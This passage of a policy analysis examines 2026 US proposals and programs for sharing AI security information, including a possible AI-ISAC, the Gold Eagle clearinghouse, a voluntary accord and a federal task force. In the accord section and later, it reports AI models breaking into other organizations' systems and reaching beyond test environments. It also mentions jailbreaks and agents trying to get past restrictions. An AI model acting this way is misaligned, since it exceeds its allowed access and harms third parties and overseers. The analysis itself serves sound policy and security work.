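The center's membership would depend on which attacks it covers. A center for attacks on AI developers could function with perhaps a dozen companies, including the main cloud services. A center for attacks that use AI would have to reach thousands of banks, hospitals and water utilities, many of which don't belong to the existing ISACs for their sectors. If the center tried to do both, developers might hesitate to describe their weaknesses to such a large group, so it would probably need a small restricted group and a separate public service.

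#### Who would run it and pay for it

Andersen said the most important task was to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. Federal officials could add intelligence that no company has, but developers may tell them less if they expect the information to reach a regulator. An industry-run center would ease some of that fear, though members could withhold embarrassing information from the government.

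Officials do not appear to have said who would pay for the center. The largest developers could easily afford dues, and the Forum has already allocated more than $10 million for AI security research and testing. But a center that depended on their money might neglect the hospitals and utilities that use their products. Federal funding would make it easier to serve everyone, but it could be interrupted, as when a lapsed contract left the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative short of staff.

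The center's purpose differs from that of the safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Rival designs

The main alternatives overlap, and the government could adopt more than one. A new infrastructure sector, for example, could rely on an existing ISAC.

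#### Using the existing centers

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the country does not need a new center. The information technology industry's ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and it exchanges information with other sectors' ISACs through a national council. The government can already use these channels to share any intelligence it has about an AI-powered attack.

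Its main argument is that AI is one of many tools attackers use. A bank's security team needs to know which threats matter most to banks, whether or not a model wrote the malicious email, and its sector's ISAC is best placed to tell it. Phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions.

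Both organizations have an interest in this conclusion, since a federal center could compete with them. The more serious objection is that the existing ISACs developed to deal with ordinary break-ins, and their members may have little experience with jailbreaks or with models that develop dangerous biological knowledge. The Forum has more of the necessary expertise but doesn't include the banks and utilities, and Anthropic, a member, still asked the government for new channels in 2025.

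As a compromise, the information technology ISAC could host a group for AI developers, as it did for food companies. The developers could start quickly and find out whether they need a separate center before anyone pays for one.

#### A government threat fusion center

A fusion center brings together analysts from several organizations to combine what they know. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for one linking the government with frontier developers. It would deal with the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons as well as for cyberattacks.

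Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign weapons program is having trouble producing a particular toxin. Meanwhile, a developer notices several accounts asking detailed questions about that production step. The developer thinks the users could be students, and the agency doesn't know that anyone is using AI. If they shared what they knew, they might connect the accounts to the program. Hersman points out that intelligence about such programs is highly classified and that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological misuse. Biological attacks are also too rare for companies to learn from experience, as they can with cyberattacks.

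Hersman's other argument comes from a dispute in June 2026. The government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic restored access 18 days later after reaching an agreement. It disputed the decision, saying that a narrow jailbreak had triggered it. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went. A permanent center could have let their experts examine the jailbreak together before anyone decided to take down a model.

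The same dispute is also the best reason to doubt that the center would work. A developer that reported a new jailbreak would be giving evidence to a government that had recently taken a product off the market because of a jailbreak. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and thinks closer contact is more necessary as a result. But the Frontier Model Forum warned in May that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements, and the risk of losing a product is a much stronger deterrent. The center would probably need a rule that keeps its reports away from officials who can restrict a model, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The electricity industry's ISAC is similarly separated from the staff who enforce grid rules.

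Staffing would be another difficulty, since developers would need people with clearances to see the most useful material.

#### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, a coalition organized by the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for an exchange called SAFE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 technology organizations are involved and have invited others to help write the rules.

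Under the draft, a company would confidentially report a security incident or a near miss involving an AI system. SAFE would make sure any affected organization heard about it promptly. Experts would then review everything that might have contributed, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use and the people monitoring it. They could publish the lessons as tests or detection rules for other companies to run. No single company could control the findings.

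The proposal focuses mainly on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. When an agent gains access to something it shouldn't, there may be no software flaw to patch and no malicious address to block. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports. A company has to deal with a break-in once the victim finds out, but an agent that tries to get past a restriction and fails usually leaves no public trace. Other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt.

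But these are also the incidents a company can most easily keep to itself. SAFE promises confidentiality, but it would respect members' existing legal obligations, so a report might still come out in a lawsuit or a government investigation. The group's size is also a concern, because many of SAFE's 120 organizations compete with or buy from each other, and even the largest banks preferred a small group for discussing their worst weaknesses. SAFE could reduce the problem by letting a small review team see the full report and giving everyone else only the lessons.

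#### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The sector would cover model designs, weights, testing systems, chips, data centers and the platforms that deliver models to users. AI companies could form a sector coordinating council and talk to agencies privately under ANCHOR-CI. According to Johnson, designation also gives companies access to federal services, often free, such as help after an attack and company-specific threat intelligence.

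The group bases its case on how many other industries depend on a few models. If banks, power companies and hospitals all rely on the same model, an attack on it could disrupt them all at once. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA should lead because it already coordinates security across departments. Designation would also cover physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers, which the other designs mostly leave out.

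The main practical objection to making CISA the lead agency is that staff cuts have left it poorly placed to take on a new sector. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have also played more prominent roles in AI security under Trump, so choosing CISA would probably start a dispute over authority. Frontier developers may also need CISA's free security services less than most companies do.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself make companies share information either. Most water utilities still don't belong to their sector's ISAC, while the space industry, which isn't a designated sector, founded its own.

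## Government forums with AI developers in 2026

While the AI-ISAC remained a plan, the Trump administration started three other arrangements with AI developers in 2026.

| Arrangement | Started | Purpose | What AI companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | July 14 | Fix flaws in software that others depend on | Help find flaws with their models |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | Strengthen companies' internal controls over their own models | Check themselves and hire outside auditors |
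| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Coordinate federal agencies' dealings with AI companies, infrastructure owners and the public | Talk to officials and report incidents |

Gold Eagle comes closest to testing the partnership model with AI developers in practice, because it has been receiving reports of real flaws since July.

### The June 2026 executive order

New AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could fix them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited one of the most capable models, Mythos, to a small group of partners such as large technology companies and banks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the same day Anthropic announced it was adding 150 organizations to that group.

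Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department (through NSA) and CISA. Companies could choose whether to take part.

The order also has the NSA's director use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The final order rules out using these provisions to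 create a licensing requirement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, but it requires nothing of them, so their praise is weak evidence that they will share much. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Trump to publish the framework for early access. Without the published text, outsiders could not tell what developers had agreed to provide or what the government had promised them in return.

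### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened 12 days after the July 2 deadline listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The administration did not name the participating companies, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that developers of open-source AI models were included but did not say which ones, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story. Outsiders therefore can't apply the participation test, which requires comparing the participants with a full list of frontier developers.

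#### The intended path from discovery to repair

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to examine an open-source program that thousands of hospitals and utilities also run. The model finds a flaw that would let a hacker take over their computers. On paper, the repair would go like this:

1. Before the search, Gold Eagle coordinates who scans which software, so that ten companies don't all examine the same program.
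2. The bank reports the flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government. Anyone can submit a report.
3. Automated tools, including AI, check the report, look for duplicates and help rank it by urgency.
4. If the report qualifies, it opens a case for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the software's developers normally keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle the case.
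5. The volunteers who maintain the program write a patch. The order gives officials no power to make them do it.
6. Gold Eagle helps distribute the patch and tells infrastructure operators why it matters. Each hospital still has to install it.

Gold Eagle directly controls only the middle of this process. It can sort reports quickly, but repairs depend on volunteers who may be busy and hospitals that may not want to interrupt their systems.

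The government's description of Gold Eagle became more modest within a month. At launch, the White House (2026) called it "a new operational model for cyber defense". *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August CISA described it as software for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports, to supplement private efforts. CISA may have been describing only the software rather than the whole program. But if that software is most of what exists, Gold Eagle is closer to an improved system for receiving reports than to the coordinated system of scanning and patching that Trump ordered.

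#### Experts' doubts in August

Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch doubted that a small, voluntary program could handle so many flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, pointed out that Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning only among its participants. Other researchers will keep examining whatever they like and reporting their findings directly to developers. She thought stopping federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans was a more realistic goal.

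Moussouris also said that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 reports arrive each day, the software removes 90 percent, and each of the remaining 100 takes an analyst three hours. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could handle about 53, so the backlog would grow by about 47 a day. After 30 days, a new report would wait about 26 days. If the software removed 95 percent, the analysts could handle the remaining 50 each day and no backlog would form.

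Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought concern about false reports was a bit outdated, because organizations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. If he is right, the software can discard fewer reports, which will leave more of the work to analysts and volunteers.

Critics also objected to the choice of the Treasury. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris said the department lacked both experience in coordinating repairs and the trust that researchers had built with CISA and the CERT center over decades. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Rebuilding it looked unlikely because the White House had proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan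 Center.

Industry had also started its own programs: Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft supported, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Lorenc had a competing program to promote in Athena, but he was more positive about Gold Eagle than Stamos was and hoped the programs would work together.

A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers, as Moussouris noted. The NSA's involvement is another reason for caution, because the order does not specify whether the agency can see reports before a patch exists and does not forbid it from using them for spying. After the Snowden leaks, companies would probably want a public rule on this.

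#### Benefits the experts allowed

The same experts thought the government could usefully help decide which flaws matter most. Officials know more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they could help developers choose what to fix first. They could also tell a utility how to protect old industrial equipment that it can't patch. Moussouris thought a well-run clearinghouse could make a large volume of AI reports usable for defenders.

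A ranking could also avoid some of the trouble with security clearances. If NSA knows from a secret source that hackers want to exploit a certain flaw, Gold Eagle could move that flaw to the top of the list without explaining why. A hospital's technician could then act on the ranking without a clearance, if the hospital trusted it.

Small operators might gain the most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing could help local governments that lack the resources to find and deal with new flaws themselves. In the same article, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, worried that companies would hold back information because it was unclear how the law would protect them, especially when reporting a flaw that had no fix. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 sharing act,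 whose future was still unsettled in early December. The law firm Steptoe also asked who at a company should have the authority to report and whether legal privilege would apply.

#### How to tell whether it works

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it did not say how many flaws the program had received or how many had been fixed by developers. In August it was still unclear how much the program would add. Moussouris urged the government to set a baseline immediately, warning that otherwise nobody would ever know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

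The baseline should include how long developers take to fix a flaw and how long users take to install the patch. In March, the security firm Mandiant estimated that the average patch came seven days after the first attack code for the same flaw. Gold Eagle would improve security if it helped close that gap for widely used software. The clearinghouse could also ask developers whether they already knew about each flaw, as Carnegie Mellon researchers did with NSA signatures in 2011.

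A fair comparison would be difficult because Gold Eagle will probably receive the more complicated cases, which take longer to fix. Gold Eagle could instead choose at random which of several similar, less urgent flaws get extra help from its analysts, and compare how soon developers fix those flaws and the rest. Most developers would presumably agree to this if Gold Eagle already had too few analysts to help everyone.

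Faster reporting may achieve little at organizations that are slow to act. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues from recent incidents that the government and most private organizations still lack basic processes.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were represented by their chief executives, and OpenAI by its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

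1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
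4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

The concern about models breaking into systems followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet during tests. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

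Public companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and a board committee. But financial auditors follow detailed published standards, and executives who falsify accounts can go to prison. The AI companies have agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord has no penalties.

#### Why the government chose a voluntary accord

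Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that companies have enough reason to behave well because a failure would put their businesses at risk. He expected them to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the leaders who signed would provide oversight and transparency. In the June order, Trump had also objected that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

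The argument about companies' own interests is partly right, because a developer could lose its customers after a serious incident. But as with other infrastructure, outsiders would bear part of the damage, so the developer may still spend too little on prevention.

Companies also can't police each other unless they know what the others are doing. In Mascellino's account, each company's audit results go to its own board, and the regular meetings are about standards. The companies could share the results at these meetings, but the reported terms don't require them to.

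Signatories face one possible legal consequence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a signatory that falsely advertised passing an outside audit. A signatory that admitted skipping the audit would probably be safer.

Encouragingly, the signatories include xAI, the only major American developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. But two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. In early December the accord was less than ten weeks old, too new to judge by whether the companies had fewer incidents. An earlier sign of progress would be all six companies naming their outside auditors and publishing the standards those auditors use.

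### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton would lead it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman.

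Other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so it should be able to settle disputes between agencies quickly.

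Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure owners and civil society groups. Trump also told it to reach out to consumers and religious organizations and to help keep the United States ahead in AI, so security is only one of its concerns.

CISA had no visible role in the task force at its launch, Geller reported, although it helps run Gold Eagle. Bessent's membership connects the task force to Gold Eagle through the Treasury.

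Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on October 16 that the Force had told AI labs to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began that week, they will end in mid-February 2027.

Ferguson's role could make companies reluctant to comply, because a developer that reports an incident to the Force is also telling the head of an agency that could investigate it. Like the electricity ISAC, the Force could keep reports away from enforcement staff. For example, Clayton's office could receive the reports and limit what it passes to the FTC.

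In November the Force was still discussing how companies should report attacks and share information, so it was too early to judge whether the Force had improved security.

### Warnings about theft by foreign governments

None of the three arrangements, as publicly described, gives developers intelligence about foreign governments' attempts to steal their models. Trump's June order made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its text in the Federal Register creates no channel for warning developers about such theft. The closest provision lets agencies share with developers the results of their classified tests of models' capabilities.

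Gold Eagle could still make theft harder. AI companies use much of the same software as banks and hospitals, so a patch for a common program also closes a way into a developer's network. But no patch would stop a thief who bribed an employee or used a stolen password. The accord's outside auditors could check a company's defenses against theft, though the four layers focus on how models behave. An auditor without access to intelligence would also not know which companies foreign spies were targeting.

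The Force is the best placed of the three to provide warnings, because Clayton oversees the agencies that collect this intelligence. Its announced remit covers coordination and outreach, and it has asked companies to report incidents to the government. Officials could be warning developers through the Force or NSA's AI security center without announcing it.

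## What the record predicts for a frontier AI security partnership

Frontier developers resemble the big banks in size, wealth and exposure to foreign hackers, and the banks built one of the strongest infrastructure partnerships. But the developers have a much worse relationship with the government than the banks do. In 2026 federal officials forced one developer to take its models offline and subpoenaed two developers, while asking the whole industry for voluntary help. Developers would therefore probably join a security partnership and use it to share information about foreign attackers, but say little about their own failures.

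### How developers rate on each factor

The factors in this table are the ones that seemed to explain why some sectors cooperated better than others.

| Factor | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms, or few of them | Favorable | Seven companies include every major American developer |
| Money and skilled staff | Favorable | Huge cash reserves; recruits from the FBI and CIA |
| Serious threat to the firm | Favorable | Foreign spying and large-scale copying of models |
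| Losses that spread between firms | Mixed | Copying hurts several developers, but a theft of weights mainly hurts one developer and the public |
| Pressure from a regulator | Mixed | Sudden interventions, but no settled federal security rules |
| Rivalry | Probably unfavorable | The most useful facts about a model are often trade secrets |
| Earlier cooperation and trust | Unfavorable | A sharing agreement less than two years old; repeated disputes with the government |
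| A capable lead agency | Unfavorable | Several agencies share the work and none clearly leads |
| Quick detection of silent members | Unknown | The Frontier Model Forum publishes no counts of contributions |

A frontier AI partnership's clearest advantage is money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. Congress authorized only $75 million a year for the two water security programs that the large utilities described to the Senate.

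Developers are also spending on security staff and physical security. Constantin reported that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that a former NSA director sits on the company's board. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI lab. OpenAI announced in November that outside researchers would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defenses.

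These steps show effort, but outsiders can't tell how well they work. Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied the labs' security with the US government, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all of them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Gladstone relied on interviews with lab employees, intelligence officers and hackers, and some of the labs' recent hiring came after its assessment. If Gladstone was right, the labs' money and talent had not been enough to keep the party out.

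The frontier AI companies share an adversary, and having a shared adversary helped cooperation over Ukraine in 2022. US officials estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profits, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' passwords.

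The advantage of having few firms may not last. In its April action plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking capability would soon spread beyond a few American labs. If that happens, a partnership of seven companies could still protect the most valuable weights, but it would cover a shrinking share of the dangerous models.

#### Rivalry and antitrust law

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A company in that position has good reason to hide what its next model can do. Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model suggested that rivalry could encourage companies to share security information, but a report on a dangerous new capability also reveals research progress.

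The June dispute over Anthropic's models gave developers another reason to be cautious about sharing flaws with each other. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the dispute began when Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak of Fable. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether Amazon also used that channel. Amazon may have had good safety reasons to go to the government, but a developer may now wonder whether a flaw it describes to another member will reach officials who can restrict its product.

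Antitrust law makes companies cautious too. According to Legis1's summary of the June congressional hearing, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, said antitrust limits had prevented even basic industry conversations about how to counter distillation. Yet two months earlier, three Forum members were reportedly sharing information to detect it. Both accounts could be true if lawyers allowed companies to exchange evidence but not to agree on a response, such as which customers to cut off.

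Congress has considered a remedy. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill from July on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier model risks. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an exemption for companies that exchange information in good faith exclusively for AI security, and it would also cover some coordinated delays. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

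#### Relations with the government

The June takedown was one of several disputes. In March, the government had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

Banks also face powerful regulators, but bank examiners work from published rules and visit regularly. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the government's handling of frontier models felt "very ad hoc". Ad hoc pressure may make a developer spend more on security, but it gives the developer less reason to be open with officials.

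Clearances add a practical problem, since researchers on work visas normally can't get one.

### Whether the 2026 inquiries have reduced sharing

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency has also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies and plans to contact more organizations.

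A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that anything written for a government forum might end up in the investigation. Meeting under ANCHOR-CI would keep the public out, but it probably wouldn't stop the FTC from demanding a company's own notes and reports. Anthropic's listing documents warn of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has become less open.

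No public evidence shows that the inquiries have reduced sharing. But companies do sometimes withhold information when they feel legally exposed. In the closest precedent, the oil and gas companies refused to hand over their working groups' findings after CIPAC closed.

There is weak evidence in the other direction. On October 21, six days after the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which described how its models had compromised part of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. But the incident was already public, and a near miss unknown outside the company would better test its candor.

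The Forum could investigate this by counting each member's monthly reports. If reports from Anthropic and OpenAI fell after mid-October while those from the other four members held steady, the subpoenas would be a likely cause. With only six companies, one unusual month could skew the comparison, and the other four may already be reporting less because they expect subpoenas too.

### Predictions for participation, information flow and security gain

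These predictions assume that the government starts a voluntary security partnership for frontier developers, and cover its first two years. The seven companies are the Forum's six members and xAI. The percentages are judgments based on a few imperfect comparisons.

| Test | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | At least five of the seven companies join and stay | 85% | Three or more stay out or leave |
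| Information about outsiders | Most members regularly exchange reports on foreign hackers, copying and false job applicants | 75% | An independent count finds that at least half contributed almost nothing |
| Information about themselves | Members promptly report fewer than half of their serious near misses | 75% | Auditors compare internal incident logs with the reports and find that most arrived promptly |
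| Warnings from the government | Most members say they rarely get timely warnings that are new to them | 65% | An independent survey finds that most regularly do |
| Security gain | No published comparison shows that the partnership reduced attacks or losses | 90% | A credible evaluation shows a reduction |

Joining requires little of these companies and earns them goodwill with the government. Six of the seven have already signed the Forum's agreement, and the seventh, xAI, signed the White House accord. The main reason for doubt is that Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, and another dispute like the one in June could drive a company out. As with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, participation could also look healthy long after the useful members had stopped contributing.

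Companies will probably share information about outside threats more readily than reports of their own near misses. A warning about a Chinese hacking group embarrasses nobody and protects a market that all the companies want to keep. Reporting a near miss exposes a company to legal and commercial risks, and the company can usually keep the incident secret. A rule separating the partnership from enforcement would make candor more likely, as would an antitrust exemption.

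The prediction about government warnings is based largely on complaints from industry insiders in GAO's 2010 survey. It deserves less confidence because an agency can brief seven companies much more easily than a whole sector. The BIOS warning shows that a small group can receive valuable secrets.

The last prediction has the firmest basis. The government has run at least seven relevant programs or groups of programs:

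- the sector councils
- the Enduring Security Framework
- the 2011 defense contractor pilot
- Enhanced Cybersecurity Services
- NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center
- Automated Indicator Sharing
- the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

None of the seven programs appears to have published a comparison showing that it reduced attacks or losses. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next program a (0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or about 11 percent, chance of publishing one. The true chance may be lower, because most of the seven programs ran for much longer than two years. Seven companies are also far too few for a randomized study that could work with water utilities.

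The partnership might succeed without the public ever learning of it, so a lack of published proof would not mean that it had failed. There is perhaps a 55 percent chance that at least one warning would lead to an important repair, as the BIOS briefing did. An inspector general with access to classified records could refute this prediction by finding that no member had changed its defenses because of a warning. Carnegie Mellon's method would be the best available to evaluators.

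### Stolen weights and interrupted services

The older partnerships mostly tried to keep services running. A utility can restart a pump and a bank can restore its records, which is why telecommunications companies persuaded DHS in 2006 to emphasize quick recovery more. A developer can't reverse the theft of model weights in that way, because the thief can keep copying them and run them without safeguards.

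Prevention therefore matters more for weights than for most infrastructure, and the weakest developer matters most. Suppose six developers have equally dangerous models, and that each year a foreign service has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from each of five of them and a 20 percent chance at the sixth. If the risks are independent, the chance that it gets at least one set is

1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.80) ≈ 38 percent.

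If a partnership halves the risk at the five stronger companies, the total risk falls to about 30 percent. If instead the sixth company catches up with the others, the total falls to about 26 percent. As Gleave told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." A spy who can choose a target will probably look for the weakest one, which makes the problem worse than these invented numbers suggest.

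Theft is sometimes less final than this suggests. Legis1 reported that a witness at the June hearing acknowledged that models anyone can download were only a few months behind the frontier. Stolen weights could lose much of their value within a year, though a few months' lead might matter greatly in a war. Finding out about a theft also helps a company stop the next one, since a thief who keeps access can steal each new model.

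Defense contractors are a better comparison for AI developers than water or power companies are, because foreign spies wanted the contractors' designs. Large contractors already knew most of the information in NSA's signatures, and some urgent warnings about thefts in progress reached companies too slowly. AI developers could face both problems.

Even that comparison is incomplete, because most of the sharing programs looked for hackers and their software. An employee with a valid password may leave no malicious file or internet address to share. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, reports that in January a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information while building a business in China. The infrastructure record contains little evidence on whether companies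 will tell each other about suspicious people. Doing so raises questions of privacy and fairness that sharing a malicious file does not.

### A foreign service tries to recruit an engineer

Developers already expect foreign intelligence services to approach their staff. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and that state-backed actors could pressure its employees. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), OpenAI has trained its staff to recognize honeypots, in which a spy uses romance to get information.

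Suppose a foreign intelligence service sets up a fake consulting firm. On day 1, the firm offers to pay an engineer at developer A, who works on the systems that store model weights, for a seemingly harmless chat about the industry. On day 10, it makes the same offer to an engineer at developer B, who reports it to B's security team. On day 20, a US intelligence agency learns from a secret source that the firm is a front, but not whom it has approached. By day 60, the engineer at A has taken several payments and is ready to copy files.

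The table shows these events under three partnership designs. The broad council is a sector council with dozens of members. In the executive forum, officials brief chief executives in secret, as NSA did from 2009. In the operational center, cleared analysts from each developer work alongside government analysts every day.

| Day | Broad council | Executive forum | Operational center |
|---|---|---|---|
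| 10 | B's security team keeps the offer to itself, because the next meeting is weeks away | B's security team sees no reason to tell its chief executive | B's analyst gives the firm's name to the other developers' analysts |
| 11 | A knows nothing | A knows nothing | A's analyst searches company email and finds the engineer's messages |
| 20 | The agency starts writing an unclassified warning | The agency asks to brief the executives | The agency's analyst recognizes the name and alerts the FBI |
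| 35 | All members get general advice about fake consultants, without the firm's name | The executives learn that a foreign service is recruiting their engineers | A has limited the engineer's access, and the FBI is investigating |
| 60 | The engineer copies the files | The engineer copies the files unless A has already tightened its controls | The engineer can no longer reach the weights |

The center does best here because B's clue reaches A within a day and nobody has to declassify anything. But if the engineer used a personal account instead of company email, A would find nothing on day 11, and the agency's information on day 20 would confirm the threat without identifying the target.

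The center would also have the most ways to fail. The FBI might want to watch the engineer for months while A wanted to cut off the engineer's access immediately. The engineer might be innocent, and analysts might treat colleagues as suspects because of where they were born. A foreign intelligence service would want to recruit one of the analysts, who would know about investigations at every developer. B might say nothing if its lawyers feared that a report about its staff would reach a regulator.

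The executive forum is slower to find a single engineer but better at getting a company to spend money. After the briefing, A's chief executive could require two people to approve any access to the weights, even if researchers complained that it slowed their work. This would make theft harder for recruits nobody had identified. The broad council adds little in the first weeks, but its advice could reach data center contractors and small AI companies that the other two would leave out.

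A sensible arrangement would give the daily work to a small center and bring in chief executives when its analysts found a problem that required expensive changes. A council could distribute the unclassified lessons. The center would need enough analysts, which the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative lacked. It would also need to keep its files from enforcement agencies.

None of this is necessary when the agency already knows the target, because the FBI can call developer A directly. The partnership matters when several organizations each hold part of the evidence. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported in July that the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology. Feith wants companies with strategically important technology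 to have a named counterintelligence contact, so they know whom to call.

### Two readings of the record

There is wide agreement that developers need better information from the government. Hersman cites proposals from three think tanks: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and CNAS. The disagreement is over whether better information would be enough.

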